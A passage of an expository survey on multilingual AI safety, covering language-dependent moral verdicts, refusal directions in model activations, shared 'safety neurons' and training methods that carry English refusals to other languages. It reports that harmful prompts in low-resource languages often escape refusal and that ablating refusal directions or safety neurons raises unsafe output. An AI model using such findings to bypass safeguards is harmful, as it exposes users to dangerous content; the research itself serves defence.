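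The categories are also broad. One utilitarian could favour the paternity test because it protects the parents from supporting another man's child, and another could oppose it because it would humiliate the girlfriend at a vulnerable time. The judge might label both explanations utilitarian, although each is a good reason for its own verdict. Finding the same theory behind opposite verdicts is therefore weak evidence that the reasons had no effect on the verdicts.

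In a more closely matched example, someone has stopped exercising with a trainer because the trainer is taking a break after overworking. Asked whether this explanation was reasonable, the model said no in Arabic, because the trainer could no longer train people effectively, and yes in Russian, because breaks caused by overwork may mean that the trainer is ineffective. The two reasons are almost the same, so neither can fully explain its verdict. Something else must have determined whether the model counted the trainer's ineffectiveness for or against the explanation.

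Li and colleagues studied the models' priorities in a different way, by working out which features of a story predicted the verdict. They used Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into types. Five language models scored each story from −2 to 2 on six concerns: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. (Li and colleagues later split authority into family and social authority.) They then fitted the equation

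log[P / (1 − P)] = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

where P is the probability that the model blames the author and each x is the story's score for one concern. Each β shows how much that concern raises or lowers the chance of blame, and β₀ is the model's general severity.

The order of the concerns stayed much the same across languages, with an average rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 means an identical order. The overall severity changed more. Li and colleagues conclude that models keep their priorities in Chinese but apply them more leniently.

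If this is right, a model's reasons could influence its verdict in both languages without explaining why the verdict changed. A list of what is wrong with the parents' demand doesn't show how wrong the demand must be before the model condemns them, so a reader who compared only the reasons would miss a change in that threshold.

The six concerns predict verdicts only moderately well, though. Given one story in which the model blamed the author and one in which it didn't, the equation ranks them correctly about 77% of the time. The languages could also differ in ways that the equation misses. Li and colleagues also write that reasoning in Chinese can activate a different moral framework, but their evidence is three cases selected because both the verdict and the priorities changed. The average result suggests that such cases are not typical.

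They also tested whether similar reasoning leads to the same verdict, using 13,017 pairs of responses in which the same model judged the same version of a story, once with English reasoning and once with Chinese. The verdicts differed in 19.3% of all pairs, and still differed in 14.5% of the quarter with the most similar reasoning. However, the similarity score compares the overall meaning of two texts, so it could miss a single sentence that reverses the conclusion.

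When the explanations that followed the verdicts were also among the most similar, only 2.9% of verdicts differed. But the model gave its verdict first, and explanations written to support opposite verdicts will naturally differ, so this doesn't mean that the explanations had more influence.

The reasons a model gives can also change between its reasoning trace and its later explanation. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) used over 600 trolley problems and found that models tended to appeal to duties in their reasoning traces but shifted notably towards consequences when they explained their verdicts afterwards. At least some of those explanations must leave out part of the model's reasoning. Farid and colleagues combined the step-by-step reasoning and the final explanation before classifying them, so their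 results don't show which of the two the utilitarian reasons mainly came from.

So the evidence that these reasons did not produce the verdicts is suggestive at best. A more direct test would be to change the reasons and see whether the verdicts change, as researchers have done with reasoning traces in mathematics.

Farid and colleagues also searched OLMo 2's public training data for the origins of the reasons it gave. Only about 3% of the text in its English answers matched the training data word for word, and the overlap was similarly low in other languages. They take this as a sign that the model had generalised from the data instead of copying it. The matches are a poor guide to where its moral views came from. For Chinese answers, for example, the most common source was an article about executives' self-interest on an academic-assistance site.

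### Inconsistency or cultural adaptation

People disagree about whether a model's verdict should depend on the language. One view is that the same case deserves the same answer, because the parents' demand doesn't become fairer when their son describes it in Chinese. If an employer used a model to assess complaints, two employees with identical complaints could get different outcomes because they wrote in different languages. Each would see only their own verdict, so neither would know about the difference.

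On the other view, a model should reflect the norms of the people who speak the language. Communities differ over what adult children owe their parents, for example, and a good human adviser takes this into account. A model that gave the English verdict in every language would be consistent, but it might be applying the norms of English-speaking internet users to everyone else. Li and colleagues do not take a side, but they argue that developers and users should at least know when verdicts differ.

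They also point out that bilingual people tend to judge some dilemmas differently in a foreign language. The effect is therefore not unique to machines, but this is weak evidence for cultural adaptation, because the human effect comes from using a foreign language, which is different from adopting its speakers' norms.

Anthropic's stated aims fall between the two views. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values it wants its models to have, Anthropic hopes that people from many ethical traditions would find Claude's conduct sensible. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* says the company wants "sound values that can be applied contextually". A model could meet these aims while giving different verdicts in two languages, if something relevant in the context justified the difference.

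The case for adaptation justifies differences between languages only if they bring the model closer to the speakers' own views. The Chinese dilemmas that Li and colleagues used offer a rough test. Chinese annotators judged the dilemma's author to be in the wrong in 50% of them. The 13 models blamed the author in an average of 32.6% when working entirely in English and 28.9% entirely in Chinese. Twelve of the 13 moved further from the annotators' rate when they switched to Chinese. This compares only overall rates, and the 50% partly reflects how Li and colleagues converted multiple-choice questions into stories. Still, the shift is in the opposite direction from what successful adaptation would produce.

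UniMoral includes answers to a questionnaire about moral values from the people who judged its dilemmas, and Farid and colleagues tested whether these values predicted the models' choices. Concern for care did not predict them in any of the six languages, and in Arabic, Chinese and Hindi, none of the values did. However, people's questionnaire answers may not predict their own choices very well either. If so, a model that judged exactly as they did would also fail this test.

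Results from opinion surveys are more mixed. *How desirable is alignment between LLMs and linguistically diverse human users?* (2025) describes work by AlKhamissi and colleagues, who compared models' answers with those of Egyptian and American respondents to the World Values Survey. Asking in Arabic instead of English brought GPT-3.5 and AceGPT-Chat closer to the Egyptian answers, although the models matched the Americans better overall. But *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) found no consistent relationship between how well models handle a language and how closely they match the values of a population that speaks it; the two went together in only some model families.

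Some models therefore adapt to local norms on some questions, but the evidence gives little reason to assume that a particular difference in verdicts between languages reflects those norms. This criticism applies to current models, and a model could still learn to adapt well, perhaps from judgments collected in each language.

Language would still be a crude guide to which norms apply. Arabic and Spanish are each spoken in many countries, and many people write to chatbots in a second language. For example, in one of the Reddit stories, a couple who had lost their apartment because of their child's medical debts moved in with the wife's sister, who asked them to stop showering together. A model answering in English blamed the sister for imposing an unnecessary rule on guests under great stress. When answering in Chinese, it sided with her, partly on the grounds that sharing a shower can be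 awkward in "Chinese family culture", although nothing in the story suggests that the family is Chinese.

Researchers could reduce this confusion by stating where a story takes place. If the prompt said that the sisters lived in Ohio, someone who favours adaptation would have little reason to want Chinese norms applied just because the question was in Chinese. A verdict that still changed with the language would be hard to defend on either view.

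## How models represent harm and refusal across languages

What a model writes may not accurately show why it refused. When a model's weights are public, researchers can also record its internal activity while it reads a request and check whether the burglary question produces similar activity in English and Yoruba, regardless of how the model replies.

### The refusal direction

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, which it revises layer by layer. The smallest Llama-2 model, for example, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each list. Each list is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and similar prompts tend to have points close together, though no single number has an obvious meaning.

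To find what distinguishes harmful requests, researchers run a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones through the model. They record one list per prompt at a chosen layer, usually at the last token, and calculate

refusal direction = (mean of the harmful lists) − (mean of the harmless lists)

Suppose each list had only two numbers. If harmful English prompts averaged (5, 4) and harmless ones averaged (1, 1), the refusal direction would be (4, 3), with length 5. A prompt at the point (*x*, *y*) gets a score of (4*x* + 3*y*) / 5, which measures how far it lies along that direction. The average harmful prompt scores 6.4 and the average harmless one 1.4. If the model refused every prompt that scored above 4, it would refuse most harmful prompts and answer most harmless ones.

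In real models, weakening the refusal direction generally reduces refusal, and strengthening it makes the model refuse more requests, including some harmless ones. The direction therefore influences refusal rather than just correlating with it.

Researchers compare two languages' directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the directions point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The measure ignores length, so (4, 3) and (8, 6) have a similarity of 1.

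### Shared concepts and a lean towards English

Earlier work gave some reason to expect similar directions across languages. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, gave Llama-2 simple tasks such as translating the French word "fleur" into Chinese. They used the logit lens, which shows what word the model would produce if it stopped at an intermediate layer. No sensible word appeared in the first half of the layers. The English word "flower" then became likely, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end.

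Wendler and colleagues suggest that Llama-2's middle layers work with abstract concepts that lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. They prefer this explanation to the idea that the model processes text in English and then translates. A bias towards English is unsurprising, because about 90% of Llama-2's training data was English.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* that models make key decisions in an English-centred space. They tested four models and found that the lean towards English varied. When the models wrote in Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared in the internal layers for 41% of words in Aya-23, which covers 23 languages, and for 71% in Gemma-2, which was trained mainly in English. This happened mostly with nouns and verbs. Steering the models towards particular topics also worked better with directions calculated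 from English sentences than with ones calculated from the language the model was writing in.

Shared concepts do not seem to depend on English, though. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found that they form even when no language dominates the training data. In March 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude has internal features shared across English, French and Chinese. According to a summary by Willison (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku used similar internal circuits to process the same prompt in three languages.

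If "burglary" activates the same concept in every language, a refusal learned in English could carry over to the others. But these experiments did not test refusals, and they mostly used languages with plenty of available text.

### Fourteen languages in PolyRefuse

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* tested this idea on refusals in 14 languages. Its PolyRefuse dataset includes 572 harmful test prompts per language. The researchers first measured how often three small open models failed to refuse them:

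| Compliance rate (%) | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Japanese | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9 | 3.5 | 11.9 | 10.0 | 25.0 | 29.2 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.6 | 13.5 | 14.9 | 21.0 | 22.2 | 23.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.4 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 5.4 | 7.9 | 56.6 |

Many of Llama's Yoruba replies may have missed the point, since the same model understood few of Anyanwu and colleagues' Yoruba prompts.

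The refusal directions of the different languages were nearly parallel. A direction calculated from English, German, Chinese or Thai prompts also affected refusal in the other languages. When the researchers strengthened the English direction in Gemma, compliance fell to zero in most languages and roughly halved in Yoruba, to 28%. A shared direction would also fit the Stanford finding that one general safety score per model describes refusals fairly well.

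The researchers' choice of prompts may have made the directions look more alike than they are. Before calculating a direction, they removed harmful prompts that the model was not inclined to refuse. The Yoruba direction therefore comes from the minority of prompts on which the model behaved most like it does in English.

The researchers argue that the models comply so often in Yoruba because they separate harmful prompts from harmless ones less clearly outside English. They measured this separation with the silhouette score, which compares each prompt's average distance from prompts of the same kind (*a*) with its average distance from prompts of the other kind (*b*). A prompt's score is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of *a* and *b*. The average over all prompts is near 1 when the two groups are tight and far apart, and near 0 when they overlap.

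| Separation (silhouette score) | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

All three models separate harmful from harmless prompts best in English. But Llama separates them better in Yoruba than in German, despite complying with 83% of harmful prompts in Yoruba and under 4% in German. The researchers suggest that the harmful Yoruba prompts form a compact group, which raises the separation score even though the group is too close to the harmless one. If so, the score is a poor measure of the problem they describe.

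Their comparison of individual prompts is more convincing. A model's activity on the harmful prompts it answered lay between its activity on harmless prompts and on prompts it refused. When the researchers shifted this activity towards its activity on refused prompts, the model refused nearly all the harmful prompts it had answered before.

### How a shared direction can fail to trigger a refusal

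Parallel directions are compatible with very different behaviour. The two-number example can be extended to two more languages, again with a model that refuses any prompt scoring above 4:

| | Harmless average | Harmful average | Direction | Harmless score | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | (1, 1) | (5, 4) | (4, 3) | 1.4 | 6.4 |
| Language A | (−2, 0) | (2, 3) | (4, 3) | −1.6 | 3.4 |
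| Language B | (1, 1) | (2.2, 1.9) | (1.2, 0.9) | 1.4 | 2.9 |

All three directions have a cosine similarity of 1, yet the model would answer the average harmful prompt in both A and B. In language A, it separates harmful from harmless prompts as well as it does in English, but every score is 3 points lower than in English. Lowering the threshold to 1 would solve the problem. In language B, the average scores for harmful and harmless prompts are only 1.5 points apart, so a lower threshold would probably make the model refuse many harmless prompts too.

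Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, argue that many real failures resemble language A. They extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and tested the same three models. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages and 43.9% in six low-resource ones, including Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba.

The researchers then scored the prompts along a single direction calculated from ten high-resource languages. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt had more than an 85% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The models therefore represented the difference even in languages where they rarely refused. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower, and the researchers had to strengthen the direction more to get the models to refuse them.

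They used this finding to build a fix that needs no retraining. A small classifier labels each prompt as harmful or harmless, and the method strengthens the direction only for prompts labelled harmful. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each low-resource language, the average refusal rate rose to 67.2% for harmful prompts, while for harmless ones it rose only from about 10% to 12.7%.

A misplaced threshold cannot explain all the failures. In Gemma, almost all the remaining failures were harmful prompts that the classifier had labelled harmless. In Qwen, about two-thirds were prompts that the classifier had labelled correctly but that the model still did not refuse when the direction was strengthened.

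The failure may therefore come after the model has detected the harm. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied this in Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages. They calculated a "harm direction" from harmful and harmless prompts, and a second direction from responses in which the model refused or complied.

In the model's middle layers, the harm directions for English and five Indian languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. A classifier could identify the language from activity in these layers only 40% of the time, compared with over 95% near the beginning and end of the model, so the middle layers seem to represent meaning more than language. The English harm direction was about 50% longer than the others, which resembles the difference between English and language B.

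The change that accompanied a refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction and became large only in the last layers, where the languages also had less in common. Sarvam-30B sends each token through a few of its 128 sub-networks, called experts. In the middle of the model, each Indian language shared five to seven of the ten experts most closely linked to harm in English, but at the end it shared at most two. Kompella and Mahajan suggest that this is why a request can register as harmful in Tamil without producing a refusal.

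Strengthening the harm direction throughout the response turned 65% of the harmful answers tested into refusals, but only 4% of the harmless ones. A random direction of the same size changed about 13% of the harmful answers. So the harm direction influences refusal, even though it differs from the later activity that produces refusals. *HARC* (2026) also found that harm and refusal have separate directions, which diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and reported a similar structure in five model families.

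This distinction bears on whether a model refuses for the same reason in two languages. If the same harm direction leads to a refusal in English and Tamil, the two refusals share at least part of their cause. The direction is too general to show whether the model refused because of the law, the danger to the family or something else.

### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in the original PolyRefuse, so the Yoruba results might have been unusual. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and repeated the experiment on a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B.

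| | English | Belarusian | Yoruba | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance rate (%) | 4.9 | 24.7 | 61.5 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| Compliance after strengthening the English direction (%) | – | 1 | – | 41 | 43 |
| Separation (silhouette score) | 0.356 | 0.169 | 0.085 | 0.046 | 0.065 |

Separation and compliance are closely related here, unlike in the original study. The model complied most in the two languages with the worst separation, and strengthening the English direction helped least in those languages. Chance variation between prompts can't explain the gaps in separation between English, Belarusian, and the Bashkir and Tajik pair, but it might explain the small differences among Yoruba, Tajik and Bashkir. However, this pattern is based on only five languages in one model.

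Ivanova concludes that languages share the refusal direction to varying degrees. The Belarusian direction was close to the English one and influenced refusal in English and Tajik almost as strongly. The Bashkir direction was almost exactly at right angles to the English one and had little influence in any language, including Bashkir. Ivanova describes the Tajik direction in much the same way, but it substantially affected refusals in Belarusian, so it must have something in common with the others.

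These comparisons used the layer that worked best for English. Similarity to the English direction peaked five to ten layers later in Bashkir and five to ten layers earlier in Tajik. Researchers who examine only one layer could therefore miss a signal elsewhere in the model.

Belarusian may have done well because it resembles Russian, a high-resource language. Tajik is just as close to Persian, but it is written in Cyrillic rather than Arabic script, which may make the resemblance harder for a model to use. Translation quality may also have affected the results. Ivanova used knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian to check the machine translations, and was least confident about those in Bashkir.

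Strengthening the direction until a model refuses 99% of harmful prompts is also not ready to use as a safety measure, because neither Ivanova nor the original study reports how often the strengthened models refused harmless requests in these languages.

### Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili

In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) argue that models lack a universal representation of harm. They studied four African languages in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful English questions, then adapted them to local culture.

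The main measure is how much of the English refusal direction remains in the other language. If **e** is the English direction and **t** is the other language's, the retained share is

retained share = (**e** · **t**) / (**e** · **e**)

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. In the two-number example, language B retains (4 × 1.2 + 3 × 0.9) / 25 = 30%. Language A retains 100%, although the model fails to refuse in it, so this measure cannot detect every kind of failure.

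| Retained share, translated prompts (%) | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 3.7 | −0.6 | 2.1 | −7.4 |
| Llama | 5.8 | −1.6 | −7.4 | 27.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | 8.6 | 1.0 | −1.2 | −1.1 |

The retained share was below 10% in every case except Swahili in Llama. Native speakers who read the responses also found that Llama refused comparatively well in Swahili. Most cosine similarities were also close to zero, so the shares were low not only because the directions were shorter than in English.

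Cultural wording made little difference to the direction. Within each language, the directions for translated and rewritten prompts had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95, so unfamiliar cultural references can't be the main reason for the weak link to English.

It is less clear whether the results rule out a shared representation of harm. Oppong and colleagues did not include a language such as German, in which other researchers had found a direction nearly parallel to the English one. A low share in German would have meant that the method was at fault. They argue that English is a sufficient control because the models clearly separate harmful from harmless English prompts, but that separation doesn't show whether the method can detect a match between two languages.

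The negative shares are also puzzling, because they imply that harmful prompts in Amharic scored slightly lower than harmless ones on Llama's English direction. The two sets of prompts may have differed in something besides harmfulness, such as length or topic. The models also split Amharic words into many fragments and often wrote garbled Amharic, which could also have affected the scores.

Oppong and colleagues tried to connect these measurements to behaviour by calculating how likely the models were to produce a standard refusal phrase. The average probability was about 1%, which they take to mean that the models almost never refused, but a model can refuse in other words or another language. Hausa had the highest probability of the four languages, at 3.6%, despite retaining almost none of the English direction. This comparison is rough because the phrases differ between languages, but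 it gives little support for using the retained share to predict refusals. The researchers describe their evidence as correlational.

### Safety neurons

Other researchers have looked for parts of a model that affect safety in several languages. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) searched the attention mechanism for neurons that mattered for harmful prompts but not for ordinary ones. They did this separately for English and six other languages, including Chinese and Nepali, and used the term "shared safety neurons" for those that a language had in common with English. Unsafe responses tended to be less frequent in languages with more of these shared neurons.

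Xie, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Kernel*, studied a different part of the model, the feed-forward layers, and did not give English a special role. For each of six languages, they selected the 5,000 neurons that responded most distinctively to unsafe prompts, then kept only those that appeared in all six lists. These neurons, which they call the safety kernel, make up 0.12% of the feed-forward neurons they examined in Qwen3-8B and 0.15% in Llama-3.1-8B. Six unrelated lists would almost certainly have no neuron in common.

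Both teams disabled the neurons they had found and measured unsafe responses on MultiJail:

| Unsafe-response rate (%) | Original model | Random neurons disabled | Shared neurons disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared safety neurons, Qwen3-8B | 22.1 | 23.1 | 34.0 |
| Shared safety neurons, Llama-3.1-8B | 35.1 | 36.5 | 40.7 |
| Safety kernel, Qwen3-8B | 16.4 | 17.6 | 69.1 |
| Safety kernel, Llama-3.1-8B | 26.5 | 24.2 | 71.6 |

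The safety kernel is the stronger evidence that languages share some of the mechanism behind refusal. Disabling it had about 90% of the effect of disabling each language's full list, which was about four times as long. The models must also have kept writing usable text, since garbled answers would not have counted as successful attacks.

Disabling the shared attention neurons raised the rates by only 12 and 6 percentage points, compared with 33 and 36 points for disabling all of a language's safety neurons, though *Who Transfers Safety?* describes the two effects as comparable. The averages cover slightly different languages, but the gap is large enough to suggest that much of the safety mechanism in attention is not shared with English.

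Xie and colleagues also tested whether activity from one language could improve safety in another. They averaged the kernel's activity during safe refusals in English and Chinese and added the average while the model answered in other languages. Unsafe responses fell from 20.2% to 12.0% in Qwen and from 36.0% to 30.7% in Llama. The kernel therefore carries some safety information that works across languages, but most of the unsafe responses remained.

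Choosing neurons from several languages worked only slightly better than choosing them from English. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen with safe responses in several languages, its unsafe-response rate was 7.5% if the training changed the kernel and 8.3% if it changed an equal number of English safety neurons. In Llama, the rates were 5.3% and 6.8%.

Neither study included a language as poorly covered as Twi or Bashkir. Bengali, probably the lowest-resource language used to define the kernel, limited its size more than any other language. Leaving out Bengali made the kernel 17.6% larger, while leaving out Italian made it only 4% larger, so adding Twi might shrink it considerably. Two researchers worked on both studies, so neither is fully independent confirmation of the other.

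### Why the studies disagree

The choice of languages explains part of the disagreement. The evidence for parallel directions comes mainly from languages such as German, Chinese and Thai, and from Indian languages in a model built for them. The evidence against comes from Bashkir, Twi, Hausa and Amharic. A model trained on little text in a language may never have learned to connect that language's words to the shared concepts.

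Results also vary by model. Swahili had a cosine similarity to English of 0.46 in Llama and −0.15 in Mistral, so whether Swahili shares the English direction has no general answer. Yoruba's separation score was 0.29 in the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and 0.09 in the 14-billion-parameter version, although the studies may also have measured it at different depths.

But differences in languages and models can't explain the conflicting results for Amharic and Swahili. Aziz and colleagues and Oppong and colleagues both tested these languages in Qwen2.5 models of about the same size, at adjacent layers (15 and 16). Aziz and colleagues found that harmful prompts usually scored higher than harmless ones, while Oppong and colleagues found that they scored slightly lower on average. The two teams used different prompts, and one calculated its direction from ten languages while the other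 used only English. Testing each team's direction on the other's prompts would show which difference matters.

PolyRefuse takes its harmless prompts from a general collection of instructions, so they differ from the harmful ones in subject and style as well as harm. A direction that separates a request for bomb-making instructions from one for a cake recipe may partly reflect the subject rather than the harm. This would make harm look easier to detect than it is, perhaps even in a language the model barely understands.

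Ifebi and colleagues reduced this problem by pairing each harmful prompt with a harmless one of similar structure and length. They trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity to tell the two apart. The classifiers did well in high- and mid-resource languages, including some in which the models often failed to refuse harmful prompts. This supports the idea that models can represent harm without refusing. In Yoruba and Zulu, however, the classifiers' accuracy was close to chance in the late layers of all three models.

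Aziz and colleagues could still detect harm in Yoruba, but they used general harmless prompts and measured activity nearer the middle of the model. Either difference could explain the conflicting results. If the harmless prompts are responsible, the models may not recognise harm in Yoruba, and strengthening the link between recognising harm and refusing would help little. If the layer is responsible, the models recognise the harm but stop representing it before they answer. Testing the matched prompts at every layer with the direction from high-resource languages would help show which explanation is right.

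## Training experiments on whether safety carries over from English

Researchers who test a finished model usually don't know which languages its developer used for safety training. In a training experiment, researchers choose the safety examples themselves. If they train a model only on English refusals and it then refuses more harmful requests in Slovenian, the English examples caused the improvement.

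The control is imperfect because most of these experiments start from a model that its developer has already trained to refuse, perhaps in several languages. The English examples may revive what the model learned earlier instead of teaching it something new that carries over to other languages.

### Supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation

Most of the experiments use one of two standard methods. Supervised fine-tuning makes the responses in the training examples, such as a refusal of the burglary question, more likely. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), researchers give the model two responses to each request, one preferred and one rejected, and adjust it to reduce

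loss = −log σ(β[log(p₊ / r₊) − log(p₋ / r₋)])

Here p₊ and p₋ are the model's current probabilities of writing the preferred and the rejected response, and r₊ and r₋ are the same probabilities before training. The constant β controls how far the model may drift from its original behaviour, and σ is the same function as in item response theory. When training starts, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the refusal and halves that of the harmful answer, the loss falls to 0.63 when β is 0.1.

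If all the examples are in English, any change in Slovenian has to come from something the two languages share inside the model.

### Preference training in 12 European languages

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* tested whether safety carries over from English with RefusEU, a dataset of harmful requests in 12 European languages. Its six high-resource languages are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The paper calls the other six (Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian) low-resource, though all of them have far more digital text than Yoruba.

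Language models wrote both the requests and the responses. The preferred response is always a refusal that explains what is wrong with the request, and the rejected one usually complies. A reviewer read machine translations of 100 examples per language and found that every preferred response was a safe refusal. Only 57% of the rejected responses in German were dangerous, compared with 96% in Polish.

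The researchers started with two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Other developers had disabled the models' refusals by removing the refusal direction. The researchers trained each model with DPO on four sets of languages, using 2,889 pairs per language, then tested it on 1,400 new requests in each of the 12 languages.

| Unsafe-response rate (%) | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
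|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| Trained on English only | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Trained on the six high-resource languages | 2.6 | 3.8 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| Trained on all except English | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| Trained on all 12 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The paper concludes that English-only training is not enough for safety in other languages, even for the same types of harm. After English-only training, the 70B model still gave unsafe answers to 19.8% of the Slovenian requests and 13.5% of the Slovak ones, compared with 1.5% and 0.7% after training in all 12 languages.

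The paper's text describes training on all 12 languages as the safest option for both models, but its figures show that English-only training made the 8B model safer in the low-resource languages. Even for the 70B model, training on English examples alone removed most of the unsafe answers in other languages.

The 12-language selection in the 70B comparison also has 12 times as many examples as the English one, so some of its advantage could come from the extra training. Spreading 2,889 pairs across the 12 languages would separate the effect of more languages from the effect of more examples.

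In another set of runs, the researchers held the amount of data constant and trained the 8B model on one language at a time. In 7 of the other 11 languages, the model was safer after training in English than after training in the language itself, though some of the differences were small. After training in Latvian, by contrast, the model still gave unsafe answers to 8% of the Latvian requests and 35% of the English ones.

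English training may have worked so well because the starting models had already been through safety training, and removing the refusal direction doesn't erase everything they learned from it. Since many languages share much of that direction, the English examples may have restored refusal behaviour the models had already learned across languages. If so, the experiment overstates how far English training carries over in a model that has never learned to refuse. Repeating it on a model without any safety training would be a better test.

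### The language and content of the replies

After English-only training, the 8B model often stopped answering in the language of the request. In the low-resource languages, it used the right language in 84% of its replies before training and in about half afterwards. For Slovak, the share after training was only 23%. This may partly explain why the 8B model looked safer than the 70B model in Slovak, with 3.6% unsafe answers against 13.5%. The 70B model almost always replied in Slovak, so it couldn't use a refusal it had learned in English.

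Training in more languages did not reliably solve the problem. After training on all 12 languages, the 8B model answered only 22% of the French requests in French, down from 98%, although its training examples included French refusals. The paper doesn't explain the drop.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which the researchers tested without further training, is a more extreme case. It gave unsafe answers to at most 2% of the requests in any language, and it nearly always refused with the same English sentence saying it can't help. This makes it very consistent, but its refusals don't explain to a Latvian speaker, for example, what was wrong with the request.

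RefusEU could also help test whether models give the same reasons in different languages, because its preferred refusals contain reasons. The researchers graded only safety and the language of the reply, so it isn't clear whether the trained models gave good reasons in Latvian or just learned to open with an apology.

Each model's average score on a multilingual multiple-choice test of general knowledge stayed within about 0.3 percentage points of its starting level. Everyday writing suffered more. The models did 50 short tasks per language, such as rephrasing a sentence or writing a polite request, and an LLM judge scored the results from 1 to 5. After training on all 12 languages, the 70B model's average score for doing the task correctly fell from 4.15 to 3.31 in the low-resource languages, a kind of damage that a multiple-choice test can miss.

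### A penalty for representing translations differently

*Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tried to make English safety training carry over to other languages by adding a second training goal. While the model learns from English responses, it is also given translations of each request, and a penalty pushes it to represent all the versions in the same way. This requires translated requests but no responses in the other languages.

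To calculate the penalty, they take the model's activity at the last token of each version, convert it to a shorter list of numbers and scale each list to length 1. They then compute the singular values of the whole set, which measure how much of it lies along each of several perpendicular directions. For two languages whose lists have cosine similarity *c*, the singular values are

√(1 + *c*) and √(1 − *c*)

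Both values are 1 if the two lists are at right angles, and they are 1.41 and 0 if the lists are identical. The penalty is smallest when one value is much larger than the other, so training moves the lists for the English and Swahili versions of the burglary question towards the same direction.

The researchers tested this on harmful requests from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, in five high-resource and five low-resource languages. The table shows some of the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

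| Safe responses (%) | English | Bengali | Urdu | Kurdish | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 93.3 | 53.3 | 33.9 | 12.2 | 6.1 |
| DPO | 99.4 | 70.6 | 50.6 | 17.2 | 7.2 |
| DPO with the penalty | 99.4 | 95.0 | 92.8 | 97.2 | 92.8 |

With DPO alone, safety carried over partly to Bengali and Urdu but hardly at all to Kurdish and Swahili. With the penalty added, every language reached at least 91%. Gemma-2-9B improved similarly, rising in Kurdish from 17% with DPO alone to 95% with the penalty.

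The model also became more consistent on individual requests. Averaged over all pairs of languages, its responses had the same safety label 54% of the time after DPO alone and 97% with the penalty. With the penalty, safety rates were high enough to produce about 92% agreement by chance, but agreement corrected for chance (kappa) was still roughly 0.6, compared with almost zero for DPO alone.

SDRRL, another method in the comparison, trains a model on translations of its own answers in a high-resource language. It raised agreement to 84%, but the share of safe responses in English fell from 93% to 57%.

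The training data included translated requests in all ten languages tested, so these figures don't measure safety in unseen languages. Bu and colleagues also report gains in unseen languages, with limited effects on general ability. The safety rate counts Swahili and English refusals alike, which matters because English training often made the 8B model in the RefusEU experiment switch languages.

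### Using the model's English behaviour as a teacher

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* by Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) builds on the idea that a model that refuses well in English could in principle train itself to refuse in Bengali. The method uses two copies of the same model, a student and a teacher. The student receives only the Bengali version of the burglary question. The teacher also receives the English version and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. Training then moves the student's probabilities for each next word closer to the teacher's.

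The method gives more weight to a word when the teacher's confidence is high and the student gives the word a low probability. Suppose the teacher favours "cannot" with a confidence score of 0.9, and the student gives it a probability of 0.2. The weight before scaling is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72. If the student instead gives it a probability of 0.95, the weight is 0.9 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.045.

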